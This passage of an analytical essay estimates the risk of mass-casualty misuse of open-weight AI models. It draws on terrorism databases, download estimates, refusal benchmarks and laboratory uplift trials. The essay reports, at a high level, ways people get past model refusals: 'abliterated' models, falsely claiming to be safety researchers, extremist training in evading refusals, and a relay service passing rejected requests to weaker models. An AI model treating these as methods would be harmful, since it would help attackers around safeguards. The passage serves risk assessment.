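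Successful attacks can go unrecorded too, since a poisoning may look like natural illness. Carus mentions a Polish official's unconfirmed claim that the resistance killed 200 Germans with biological agents during the Second World War. The record is also skewed toward the United States, where more than a third of the individuals in START's separate database of perpetrators operated. Binder thinks the main reason is that American courts publish more.

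Plots missing from the record make attempts look rarer and more successful than they are. All 22 events that Binder attributes to opponents of abortion were attacks, compared with 2 of 22 for the far right. It seems more likely that abortion opponents abandoned some plans that never came to light than that they followed through every time.

Hoaxes have the opposite effect, because they inflate the number of cases without adding danger. START criticises older datasets for treating all sources as equally reliable and for doing little to check whether events had happened. Hoaxes can also create a false trend. Of Carus's 180 confirmed cases, 153 date from the 1990s, and he saw an explosion of criminal interest in biological agents. But he could not classify the perpetrator as a terrorist or a criminal in 94 of those 153, and almost all such cases were anthrax hoaxes. Binder's data, which exclude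 purely criminal events, show a general decline since about 2000, with no more than ten events in any year after 2017.

An estimate of p based only on terrorists would leave out criminals, even though the holder of a model can misuse it for any reason. START has begun a second database for crimes without an ideological motive. It has only 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, but they killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. Binder identifies 12 individuals who each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and all 12 had criminal motives.

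### A few attacks cause many of the deaths

Binder's figures give an average of about two deaths per attack, but this average is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Deaths in terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most attacks kill few people or nobody and a very small number kill hundreds or thousands.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Clauset and Woodard asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event or should have been expected from the record of smaller attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and defined a catastrophe as at least 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York. That toll was nearly six times that of the next deadliest attack, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq.

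Among the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, the share that killed x people or more was roughly proportional to x^(−1.4), a pattern known as a power law. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people should therefore be about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. If the pattern held exactly, the deadliest 1 per cent of these attacks would cause about 27 per cent of the deaths.

Their estimate can be roughly reproduced as follows. Each of these attacks has a probability of (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 0.00038, of killing at least 2,749 people. Among 994 attacks, the expected number that deadly is 0.38, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 per cent. This is the same formula used for holders, applied to attacks.

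The full method allows for uncertainty about the curve. Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack from the data so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried two other types of curve that fitted the data about equally well.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
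|---|---|---|
| Power law from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law with the starting point estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Their headline range is 11 to 35 per cent. When they repeated the calculation with the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, they got 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85. An attack on that scale was therefore never very improbable, but we cannot tell from the data whether the chance was one in ten or one in two.

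They also forecast the chance of another attack killing at least 2,749 people between 2012 and 2021. The chance was 19 to 46 per cent if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year, 4 to 12 per cent with 400 a year, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. No attack in those years killed that many people, although the Islamic State murdered more than a thousand captured recruits near Tikrit in 2014. The absence of such an attack hardly tests the model, because even the middle scenario made it more likely than not.

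Critics questioned the shape of the curve at its far end, where there are few data. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, doubted that an attack with knives or guns could ever kill 10,000 people, although a power law gives this some probability. Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of a catastrophic attack with explosives at 37 per cent, but it fell to about 4 per cent when Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest bombings. Clauset and Woodard replied in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) that more flexible curves risk fitting chance patterns in the data. Both points are reasonable, and 43 bombings are too few to decide between them.

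Their estimate for chemical and biological weapons is much lower, a 2.3 per cent chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths over the 40 years, with an interval from 0 to 8.5 per cent. Such attacks can be very large, but they are so rare at every size that bombs, fires and guns all contribute more to the total. The figure depends on the next attack resembling past ones, which mostly used chemicals, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a pathogen that spreads by itself, or from attackers with much better help than their predecessors had.

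### People who already have the means

The number of past attempts depends on how hard attacks have been as well as how many people wanted to carry them out. Binder's 0.8 biological attempts a year, divided by an average world population of roughly 6.8 billion, is about one attempt per eight billion people per year. If ten million holders made attempts at the same rate, there would be one about every 850 years. But most people have never had a realistic way to make a biological weapon, and a sufficiently capable model might change that.

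Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they already have the means to kill everyone on board within minutes. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994, a Mozambican airliner in 2013 and a Germanwings flight in 2015. American investigators reached similar conclusions about a SilkAir crash in 1997 and an EgyptAir crash in 1999, but the Indonesian authorities did not endorse the SilkAir finding and the Egyptian authorities rejected the EgyptAir one. Many people also suspect that a pilot caused the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014 and the crash of a China Eastern airliner in 2022.

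That makes between three and seven cases in the thirty years from 1994 to 2023. If there were 200,000 airline pilots on average, which is only a round number, they worked about six million pilot-years in that period. The annual probability that a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner is then between 0.5 and 1.2 in a million. At that rate, ten million holders would commit between 5 and 12 such acts a year, thousands of times the number from the previous calculation.

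Pilots differ from holders in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. Airlines and regulators screen pilots medically, and pilots train for years among colleagues who might notice a problem. They also normally fly with a second pilot. The Germanwings co-pilot, who had hidden his illness from his employer, waited until the captain left the cockpit. In 2023 an off-duty pilot tried to shut down the engines of an American airliner, and the crew stopped him. Nobody screens or supervises the holders of an open model, so the same means of causing harm might be more dangerous in their hands.

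Selection also matters, because hardly anyone spends years becoming a pilot in order to crash an airliner, but someone planning an attack can download a model for that purpose the same day.

Other differences suggest a lower rate for holders. Most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die, and the passengers died because they were on board. A pilot also needs only brief resolve to crash a plane, while a biological attack would take months, during which a person could lose interest, make mistakes or get caught. The pilot figure is therefore best read as a rough indication of what could happen if killing hundreds of people became almost effortless, and no existing model makes a biological attack nearly that easy.

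### What a clean record among biologists rules out

Biologists come closer to having the relevant ability. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, one year without an event rules out only rates above about three a year, with 95 per cent confidence. Similarly, if no one commits a particular act in M person-years, we can rule out only a yearly probability per person, p, above about 3/M.

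Sotos counted 180,000 scientific authors as able to end civilisation. None is known to have caused mass deaths with a pathogen from 2008 to 2015, the eight years he covered. That is 1.44 million person-years without a known event, so the upper limit on p, the probability that one such person causes a catastrophe in a given year, is about 2 × 10^(−6). If p were at that limit, a million equally able holders would cause about two catastrophes a year.

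The limit is only an upper bound. The true value could be a thousand times lower or even zero, but a record with no events cannot show that it is. To limit a million holders to one catastrophe a century, p would have to be no higher than one in 100 million. Establishing this would take 300 million person-years without an event, or almost 1,700 years for a group of 180,000 people.

Even the weak limit generously assumes that all 180,000 authors were able to cause a catastrophe. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* requires that a person be able both to obtain the weapon and to deliver it on a sufficient scale. But an author could qualify with five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, perhaps about plant breeding or the analysis of other people's data. People who never had the ability provide no evidence about what able people would do. If only 1 per cent of the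 authors were able, M would fall to 14,400 and the limit would rise to about two in 10,000. A million able holders could then cause about 200 catastrophes a year without contradicting the record.

Biologists have careers, colleagues and supervised laboratories, so a million other people with the same ability may not show the same restraint. But a holder whose skill comes from a model would probably be less able than a practising scientist.

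The same rule gives an upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds. None of the 28 biological attacks and attempts in Binder's data killed a thousand people. If they were independent, the chance of success would be at most about 10 per cent. But several were Aum's attempts, which may all have failed because it never had a harmful strain, and many others involved toxins. If the 28 counted as only ten independent attempts, the limit would rise to 26 per cent. Past failures suggest that success is difficult, but there have been too few to show that it is very improbable.

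### Do attackers imitate each other?

CBRN attacks come in bursts. Binder traces the three largest surges to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. One group was responsible for 22 of the 24 events China reported in 35 years. The 284 attacks therefore resulted from far fewer than 284 independent decisions.

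A burst of attacks by one organisation doesn't show that strangers copy each other, and copying among strangers matters more for the scattered holders of a model. Mohler notes that terrorist attacks in general are correlated over weeks and months, because attacks lead to further attacks and because outside events affect many attackers at once.

Mass shootings offer a better test, since most perpetrators act alone and have never met. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues analysed recent American mass killings with firearms. They estimated that each one raised the chance of another for about 13 days and led on average to at least 0.3 further mass killings. School shootings led to at least 0.22 more. At 0.3, imitation would increase the total number of attacks by about 43 per cent. If attacks averaged one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 63 per cent if they were independent,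 but 50 per cent with imitation, because some would come in groups.

Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek re-examined American mass killings from the same years but found no significant evidence of this short-term contagion. Rare events form some clusters by chance, so a few dozen killings a year may be too few to detect a modest effect. Neither analysis tests Amodei's suggestion that methods of mass murder come and go like fads over decades. Attackers have cited the 1999 Columbine school shooting as an inspiration many years later, and a model that covers only the two weeks after an attack would miss that influence.

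### Engineers and amateurs

If, as Amodei claims, ability and murderous intent seldom go together, people with technical training should be scarce among violent extremists. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found the opposite for one movement. In a 2009 article, they collected biographies of 404 members of violent Islamist groups and could establish what 178 of them had studied. Of these, 78 (44 per cent) had studied engineering, a far higher share than among graduates in their home countries.

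They considered whether the groups had recruited engineers for their technical skills, but found a combination of two other causes more convincing. Engineers in many Muslim countries had high ambitions and poor prospects, and engineering may attract people who like order and clear answers. Engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, so technical training by itself does not seem to make people violent.

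This seriously weakens the general claim that educated people with good technical skills do not become killers. It weakens the claim about biological skill less, because few engineers have that skill. Biographies of prominent militants are easier to find than those of ordinary members, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The article also measures the share of extremists who are engineers, whereas p depends on the share of engineers who are extremists. Even if engineers were several times more likely than other graduates to join such a group, almost no engineers would join.

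START's data on perpetrators are more relevant, because they cover only people who used or pursued a CBRN weapon. Of 541 people, 105 had some university education, including 54 who had studied at postgraduate level. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field, and microbiology was also prominent. However, the education of 393 people is unknown. Reporters may be more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one, so the known cases probably make the group look more educated than it is.

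Binder concludes that, despite these graduates, the perpetrators generally lacked significant chemical or biological skill, and he found that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and confined to criminals with inside access. Both findings fit Amodei's narrower claim that few people have both the wish to kill and the specific skills a biological attack requires. But of the 12 individuals who each killed at least five people, only one is known to have had an advanced education. People without expertise have still killed on that smaller scale by using easier methods.

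## Who holds open models now and what misuse has been recorded

Millions of people now have an AI model on their own computers, whereas most people who pursued chemical or biological weapons in past decades had no model to help them. The number of current holders who could use one for mass murder depends on which model they have, because the models that run on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones.

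### Downloads, repositories and holders

Nobody publishes a count of holders, so any estimate of N has to start from downloads. Casper and colleagues report more than three million downloads a month of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, or more than 36 million a year if the rate stays constant. Far fewer people than that have the model, because a company may download a fresh copy whenever it starts a new server, and automated tests may do so many times a day. The count also misses some people, because a university can serve hundreds of people from one copy, holders can pass the file on, and other sites offer their own downloads.

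The number of repositories is an even worse guide to how many people have open models, because it reflects how much people alter the models. A repository is a page where somebody has uploaded a version of a model, and a popular model can have hundreds, including compressed copies, translations and versions adapted to particular tasks. Some repositories have millions of downloads and others have almost none.

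The amount of memory a model needs limits who can run it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights. A compressed copy that stores each weight in half a byte takes about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights and needs about 500 gigabytes at the same compression. Running it at a useful speed usually takes a server with eight or more specialised chips. Few individuals own one, but anyone with a credit card and some technical skill can rent one by the hour.

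Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The models do have these hardware requirements, but Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, co-wrote the framework and has an interest in its conclusion.

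Dividing downloads by an assumed number per holder gives a rough estimate of N. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. If each holder accounted for 30 to 300 of these, about 3 to 30 million people and organisations had a copy. The same ratio gives 120,000 to 1.2 million holders for a year of gpt-oss-120b downloads. That model needs a powerful workstation or one data-centre chip. If 1 to 10 per cent of its holders also run a model as large as Kimi K2, roughly 1,000 to 100,000 people and organisations hold frontier-scale open models.

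| | Small models | Frontier-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Kimi K2 |
| Memory for a compressed copy | About 4 GB | About 500 GB |
| Usual hardware | Laptop | Server with several data-centre chips, owned or rented |
| Rough number of holders (N) | 3 million to 30 million | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chance of at least one act a year if p is one in a million | 95% to almost 100% | 0.1% to 9.5% |

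Both the ratio and the percentage are guesses, and either range could be wrong by a factor of ten. The gap between the two columns is more reliable than the numbers in them, so an argument about open models shouldn't combine the number of people who have a small model with the abilities of a large one. The bottom row uses the same p for both columns only to show the effect of N. If the act is a successful biological attack, p should be much lower for the small models.

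This protection weakens over time, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. Capabilities that need a server this year may run on a laptop in a few years, and the number of people who have them could then rise from thousands to millions. The use of open models is also growing, and Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, describes its growth on Hugging Face as exponential.

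Counting holders also leaves out people who use an open model without having a copy. Many companies sell access to open models they run, and their customers need only a web browser. These companies could monitor their customers as Anthropic does, but a criminal running such a service would not have to.

### Models without safeguards

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a study of how models respond to a would-be terrorist. Its researchers tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. They sent the models 627 requests for information that someone planning an attack would need. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models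 to help with terrorist operations*.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models, three in five of those tested, failed by giving a complete answer. Another 51 gave useful advice, and only two passed, both developed by Anthropic.

A model failed if it gave even one bad answer out of 627, so these results make the models sound more helpful to terrorists than they usually were. When the researchers said they were terrorists who intended to commit an atrocity, they got a usable response in just under 2 per cent of cases. When they claimed to be safety researchers, the figure was 16.9 per cent. A misuser can falsely claim to be a safety researcher, so the second figure is the better guide to how often an unaltered model would give a misuser a usable response.

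Open and closed models got similar scores in the form their developers released. "Abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests, scored far lower, and all 13 in the study failed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before the alteration and about 3 afterwards. In a pilot study that July, described in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

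Altered models are easy to find. In late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards. Casper had found about 7,000 in November 2025 by searching the site for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Different search methods may explain part of the increase, so we can't conclude that the number quadrupled in ten months. Tech Against Terrorism also found that altered versions of popular models appear online less than three days after the original. An altered version of one model from the Chinese company Alibaba appeared in less than a day, and the researchers ran an altered copy on a laptop. The probability that a determined person can get a version of a popular small model that answers requests the original would refuse is therefore close to 100 per cent.

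The answers may still be useless. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. The July pilot classed about a third of responses as giving "usable uplift" beyond what a web search easily finds, but it judged only the text, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and is likely to make mistakes on difficult technical subjects even when it answers.

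Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but told CBS News that research shows "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". A model that refuses everything resembling a dangerous request also refuses legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models would not help it investigate the attack on its servers. He is right that the number of repositories is weak evidence of intent. People want models without refusals for fiction, sexual role play and security research, or because refusals annoy them. But a misuser can download and use a model that someone else altered for a harmless reason.

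The two organisations disagree about how to respond. Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to prohibit models stripped of their safeguards and developers to make the safeguards harder to remove, but it isn't asking for an end to open releases. Jernite thinks some of its recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider system less safe. Making safeguards harder to remove would also be difficult. Casper says the best protections added after a model's main training usually withstand a few hundred steps of hostile retraining at most, though he reports better results from removing dangerous material from the training data.

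Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models. A self-described Nazi had taken an altered model, given it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi slogans. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. An extremist holder clearly made a dangerous tool available to others, but there is no public evidence that he or any of his customers planned an attack with it. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored AI" in the hands of terrorists* (January 2026) describes a possible second case, in which a user in a chat group supporting the Islamic State allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" for technical information on explosives. It is unclear whether the user ran an open model on their own computer or used a website.

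### Harms that are already common

The clearest record of misuse concerns sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has found that offenders prefer to make this material with open models. Casper reports the charity's explanation that offenders can work offline on their own devices, with little chance that anyone will detect or block them. In a 2023 investigation, the charity found almost 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children.

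For this crime, it has been certain for years that at least one holder misuses an open model. The record also shows that privacy and the absence of filters, which open weights offer criminals, influence which tools offenders choose. This is a reason to expect other misusers to prefer open models too, if the models are good enough for their purposes.

The evidence on cybercrime is less clear. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open models adapted specifically for malicious tasks, so some people certainly have the intent. But a university study of criminal forums, quoted by CoinGeek, found many requests for free access to criminal AI tools and very little discussion of whether the tools were useful. The researchers also looked for campaigns like the one Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which a criminal used the company's closed Claude model to extort money from 17 organisations,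 but found no such pattern across the wider criminal underground. Criminals who have found a profitable method may not discuss it on a forum, but these results suggest that many more people want to commit crimes with AI than have managed to do it well.

### Violent groups

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of publicly known cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. A link doesn't mean the attacker needed the tool, and the published summary doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

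The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said that both of the movement's main factions had set up specialist AI units and used AI to plan attacks, identify captured equipment, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent into an attack, and had learned with the help of AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

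Foreign operatives, including some linked to the Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and taught people how to get around refusals. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send questions to a commander or the AI unit, so a movement with thousands of fighters had few direct users. Unlike someone acting alone, those users had people to ask when a model refused.

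The former members named six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, Meta AI was built on the open Llama models at the time, and Grok's developer has published the weights of some older versions. But the AI units managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and switched accounts when a company blocked one, which is how people use online services, even those built on open models. Nothing in the published reports suggests that Boko Haram ran a model on its own computers.

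The study is strong evidence that a violent group wanted AI's help and tried persistently to get it, but it doesn't show that the group needed open weights. If the group could get what it wanted from commercial chatbots, open models added little risk in this case. Other extremists seem to behave similarly. Analysts at Moonshot, a counter-extremism organisation unconnected to the AI company of that name, told DW they had seen extremists on Telegram sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Closed services are convenient and usually better than open models, but extremists would find open models more attractive if the companies running closed services got better at detecting and banning extremist users.

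Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled any attack that would not have happened otherwise. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, though they repeatedly described practical gains. The advice also had limits. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* recounts how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eight made the jump, and eighteen died in training.

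Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. It has killed thousands of people with guns and bombs, and better advice on ordinary attacks may help such a group more than a risky attempt at something new.

### Biologists using a closed model

The best evidence about biological misuse comes from Anthropic, which can read its customers' requests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons.

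One of these concerned a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that the application described the researchers as civilians, while Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In another case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked the scientist from its more capable models, so the scientist used a weaker one. Both kinds of research can help people develop vaccines or prepare for a natural pandemic.

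Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a period of 30 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. These shouldn't be counted as 35 misusers, because the company said it could not assert that the people in its five cases intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Some of them hid what they were doing, which is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service has an innocent reason to hide too. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence that any of these users wanted to hurt people, but better evidence that a non-negligible number of people with real biological skill are using AI for work close to the most dangerous kind.

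In the chikungunya case, the applicant reached Claude through an intermediary service that automatically passed rejected requests to other models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind them, but the operator restored access with new identities. The reports don't say whether the other models had open weights, but an open model that never refuses would be useful to such a service.

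### How much the silence proves

There is no public record of anyone using an open model to carry out a biological attack, or to kill a large number of people by any other means. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that such an event would become public.

A person who questions a model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. The questions might come to light if the police seize the computer for another reason, if an accomplice talks or if the person boasts online. The table shows the probability that no such misuser becomes publicly known, assuming that each has a small, independent chance of being discovered.

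| Misusers asking privately | Each has a 0.1% chance of discovery | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |

If each such misuser has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, hearing of no cases is only modest evidence against there being a hundred of them. Someone who began by thinking none and a hundred equally likely should lower the probability of a hundred from 50 per cent to 27 per cent. A thousand misusers would be hard to reconcile with no known cases at that rate of discovery, but easy if the chance were only 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, and the record isn't quite empty, since it includes the extremist chatbot and the user in the Islamic State chat group.

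Misuse of closed models is more visible, which distorts comparisons with open models. Companies that run closed models search for misuse, publish reports about it and can give chat records to the police. Most known cases would therefore involve closed models even if misusers used both kinds equally often, so the record doesn't show that misusers avoid open models.

Serious attempts at misuse are easier to detect than questions someone asks a model in private. An attack that killed thousands would almost certainly become known, even if investigators never learned which model the attacker had used. No such attack is known, which is good evidence that no holder has yet succeeded on that scale.

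The record so far is much weaker evidence about the coming years, because the best open models of 2026 are recent and a biological attack may take a year or more to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo spent about three years on its biological programme before its anthrax releases failed. Someone who began work in the summer of 2026 with the help of a new open model would probably not have been ready by the autumn.

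## Experiments on how much a model helps a would-be attacker

An experiment can show whether a new model would help someone who tried to carry out an attack, which the record of past misuse can't. Researchers give one group a model and a similar group only the internet, then set both the same tasks. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift.

Uplift affects two of the four probabilities that make up p: that a person who makes an attempt is competent, and that a competent attempt succeeds. It doesn't change how many people want to kill. A useful model might lead more of them to try, but experiments with paid volunteers can't measure that.

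### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest trial of this kind so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practice in the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off.

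The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they made was harmless. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some useless ones.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

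The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it to detect a rise from about 19 to 40 per cent, and the specialists and forecasters in a companion survey had expected 12 and 27 per cent. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A multiplier of 1 would mean no effect, and the estimated probability that AI helped was about 85 per cent. Hong and colleagues turned to this method after so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had committed to beforehand. But other results also suggest that AI helped. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared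 with 55 per cent of those without it, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

### What the trial rules out

The trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist in two months. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below about 13 per cent. An average improvement of much more than 2.6 times per task is also unlikely. A doubling remains possible, and would matter a great deal if many people were trying.

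In the control group, about one untrained person in fifteen completed the core tasks using only websites and videos. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, warns in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* against dismissing the fact that any novices made a virus at all. If these tasks were the main barrier to a biological attack, attacks would presumably be much more common than they are.

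However, the participants worked in a stocked laboratory, where they didn't have to acquire materials, set up equipment or hide what they were doing. They also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Half of them came from biological fields, so they may have been better prepared than the disturbed loner in Amodei's argument.

### Scores on written questions

Models do far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. For each question, the person or model has to pick out all the correct statements from a list. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. According to METR (2026), it was still unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work, and the trial set out to test this.

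In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to people without scientific training, who answered some questions with AI and others with only the internet.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| The latest models alone, as of May 2026 | 55–61% |

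AI multiplied the novices' score by more than five, although largely the same models produced an estimated multiplier of 1.4 in the laboratory. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two lower scores for novices come from a group of only ten people, but the difference is too large to ignore.

AI made no significant difference on another of the eight sets of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. For that set, they had given every participant the scientific paper that described the method, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on other sets came from finding the right information. A model would then help a misuser less with work that a good paper already explains, provided that the misuser can find and understand the paper.

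Different models' scores on the test may also be hard to compare, because they can be based on different sets of questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, while the Hindustan Times article gives 322. The report's results cover only the 107 questions that don't require images. The report treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

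### Why paper and practice diverge

The traditional explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists lacked. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. Two in five participants with AI also never uploaded a photograph, so the chatbots received only written descriptions from them.

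But the trial only partly fits this explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on clean technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the people without AI succeeded. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, which required them to choose the right fragments and materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models' advice was often incorrect, so a lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. Writing in *Transformer*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio goes further, suggesting that people call some knowledge tacit because they can't keep all the relevant facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can.

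*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also warns against relying on inexperience for protection, since the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The warning is reasonable, and the number of novices who learned to grow cells supports it. But an inexperienced person may still be unable to complete an attack, because that requires combining basic skills over a long project.

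Bad advice from a model is particularly damaging to novices, who often can't recognise mistakes that a virologist could reject. Ouagrham-Gormley makes this point about AI in the Hindustan Times article. The trial's participants asked an average of 23 questions a day, but those who relied on AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

A model can score highly on a test while people who follow its advice fail in the laboratory, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Suppose that a project depends on ten decisions and any mistake ruins it. If a model's advice is right 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, all ten decisions will be right only 0.6 per cent of the time. If the advice is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten will be right 60 per cent of the time. People can repeat a failed step, so the real effect is less extreme, but they have to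 work out which step failed. As models improve, uplift could therefore stay barely visible for years and then become large quite quickly.

### Tests with newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and their successors seem to make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their main example, an older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommends the correct ones. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, observed something similar in newer models in May 2026.

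Accurate advice does not guarantee that a novice will succeed, though, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models had reported results by early November. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the first trial, had scheduled a follow-up for later in the year. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the trial, recommends running a trial every six months. At that pace, each result would still describe models several months old, but the trend between trials would be informative.

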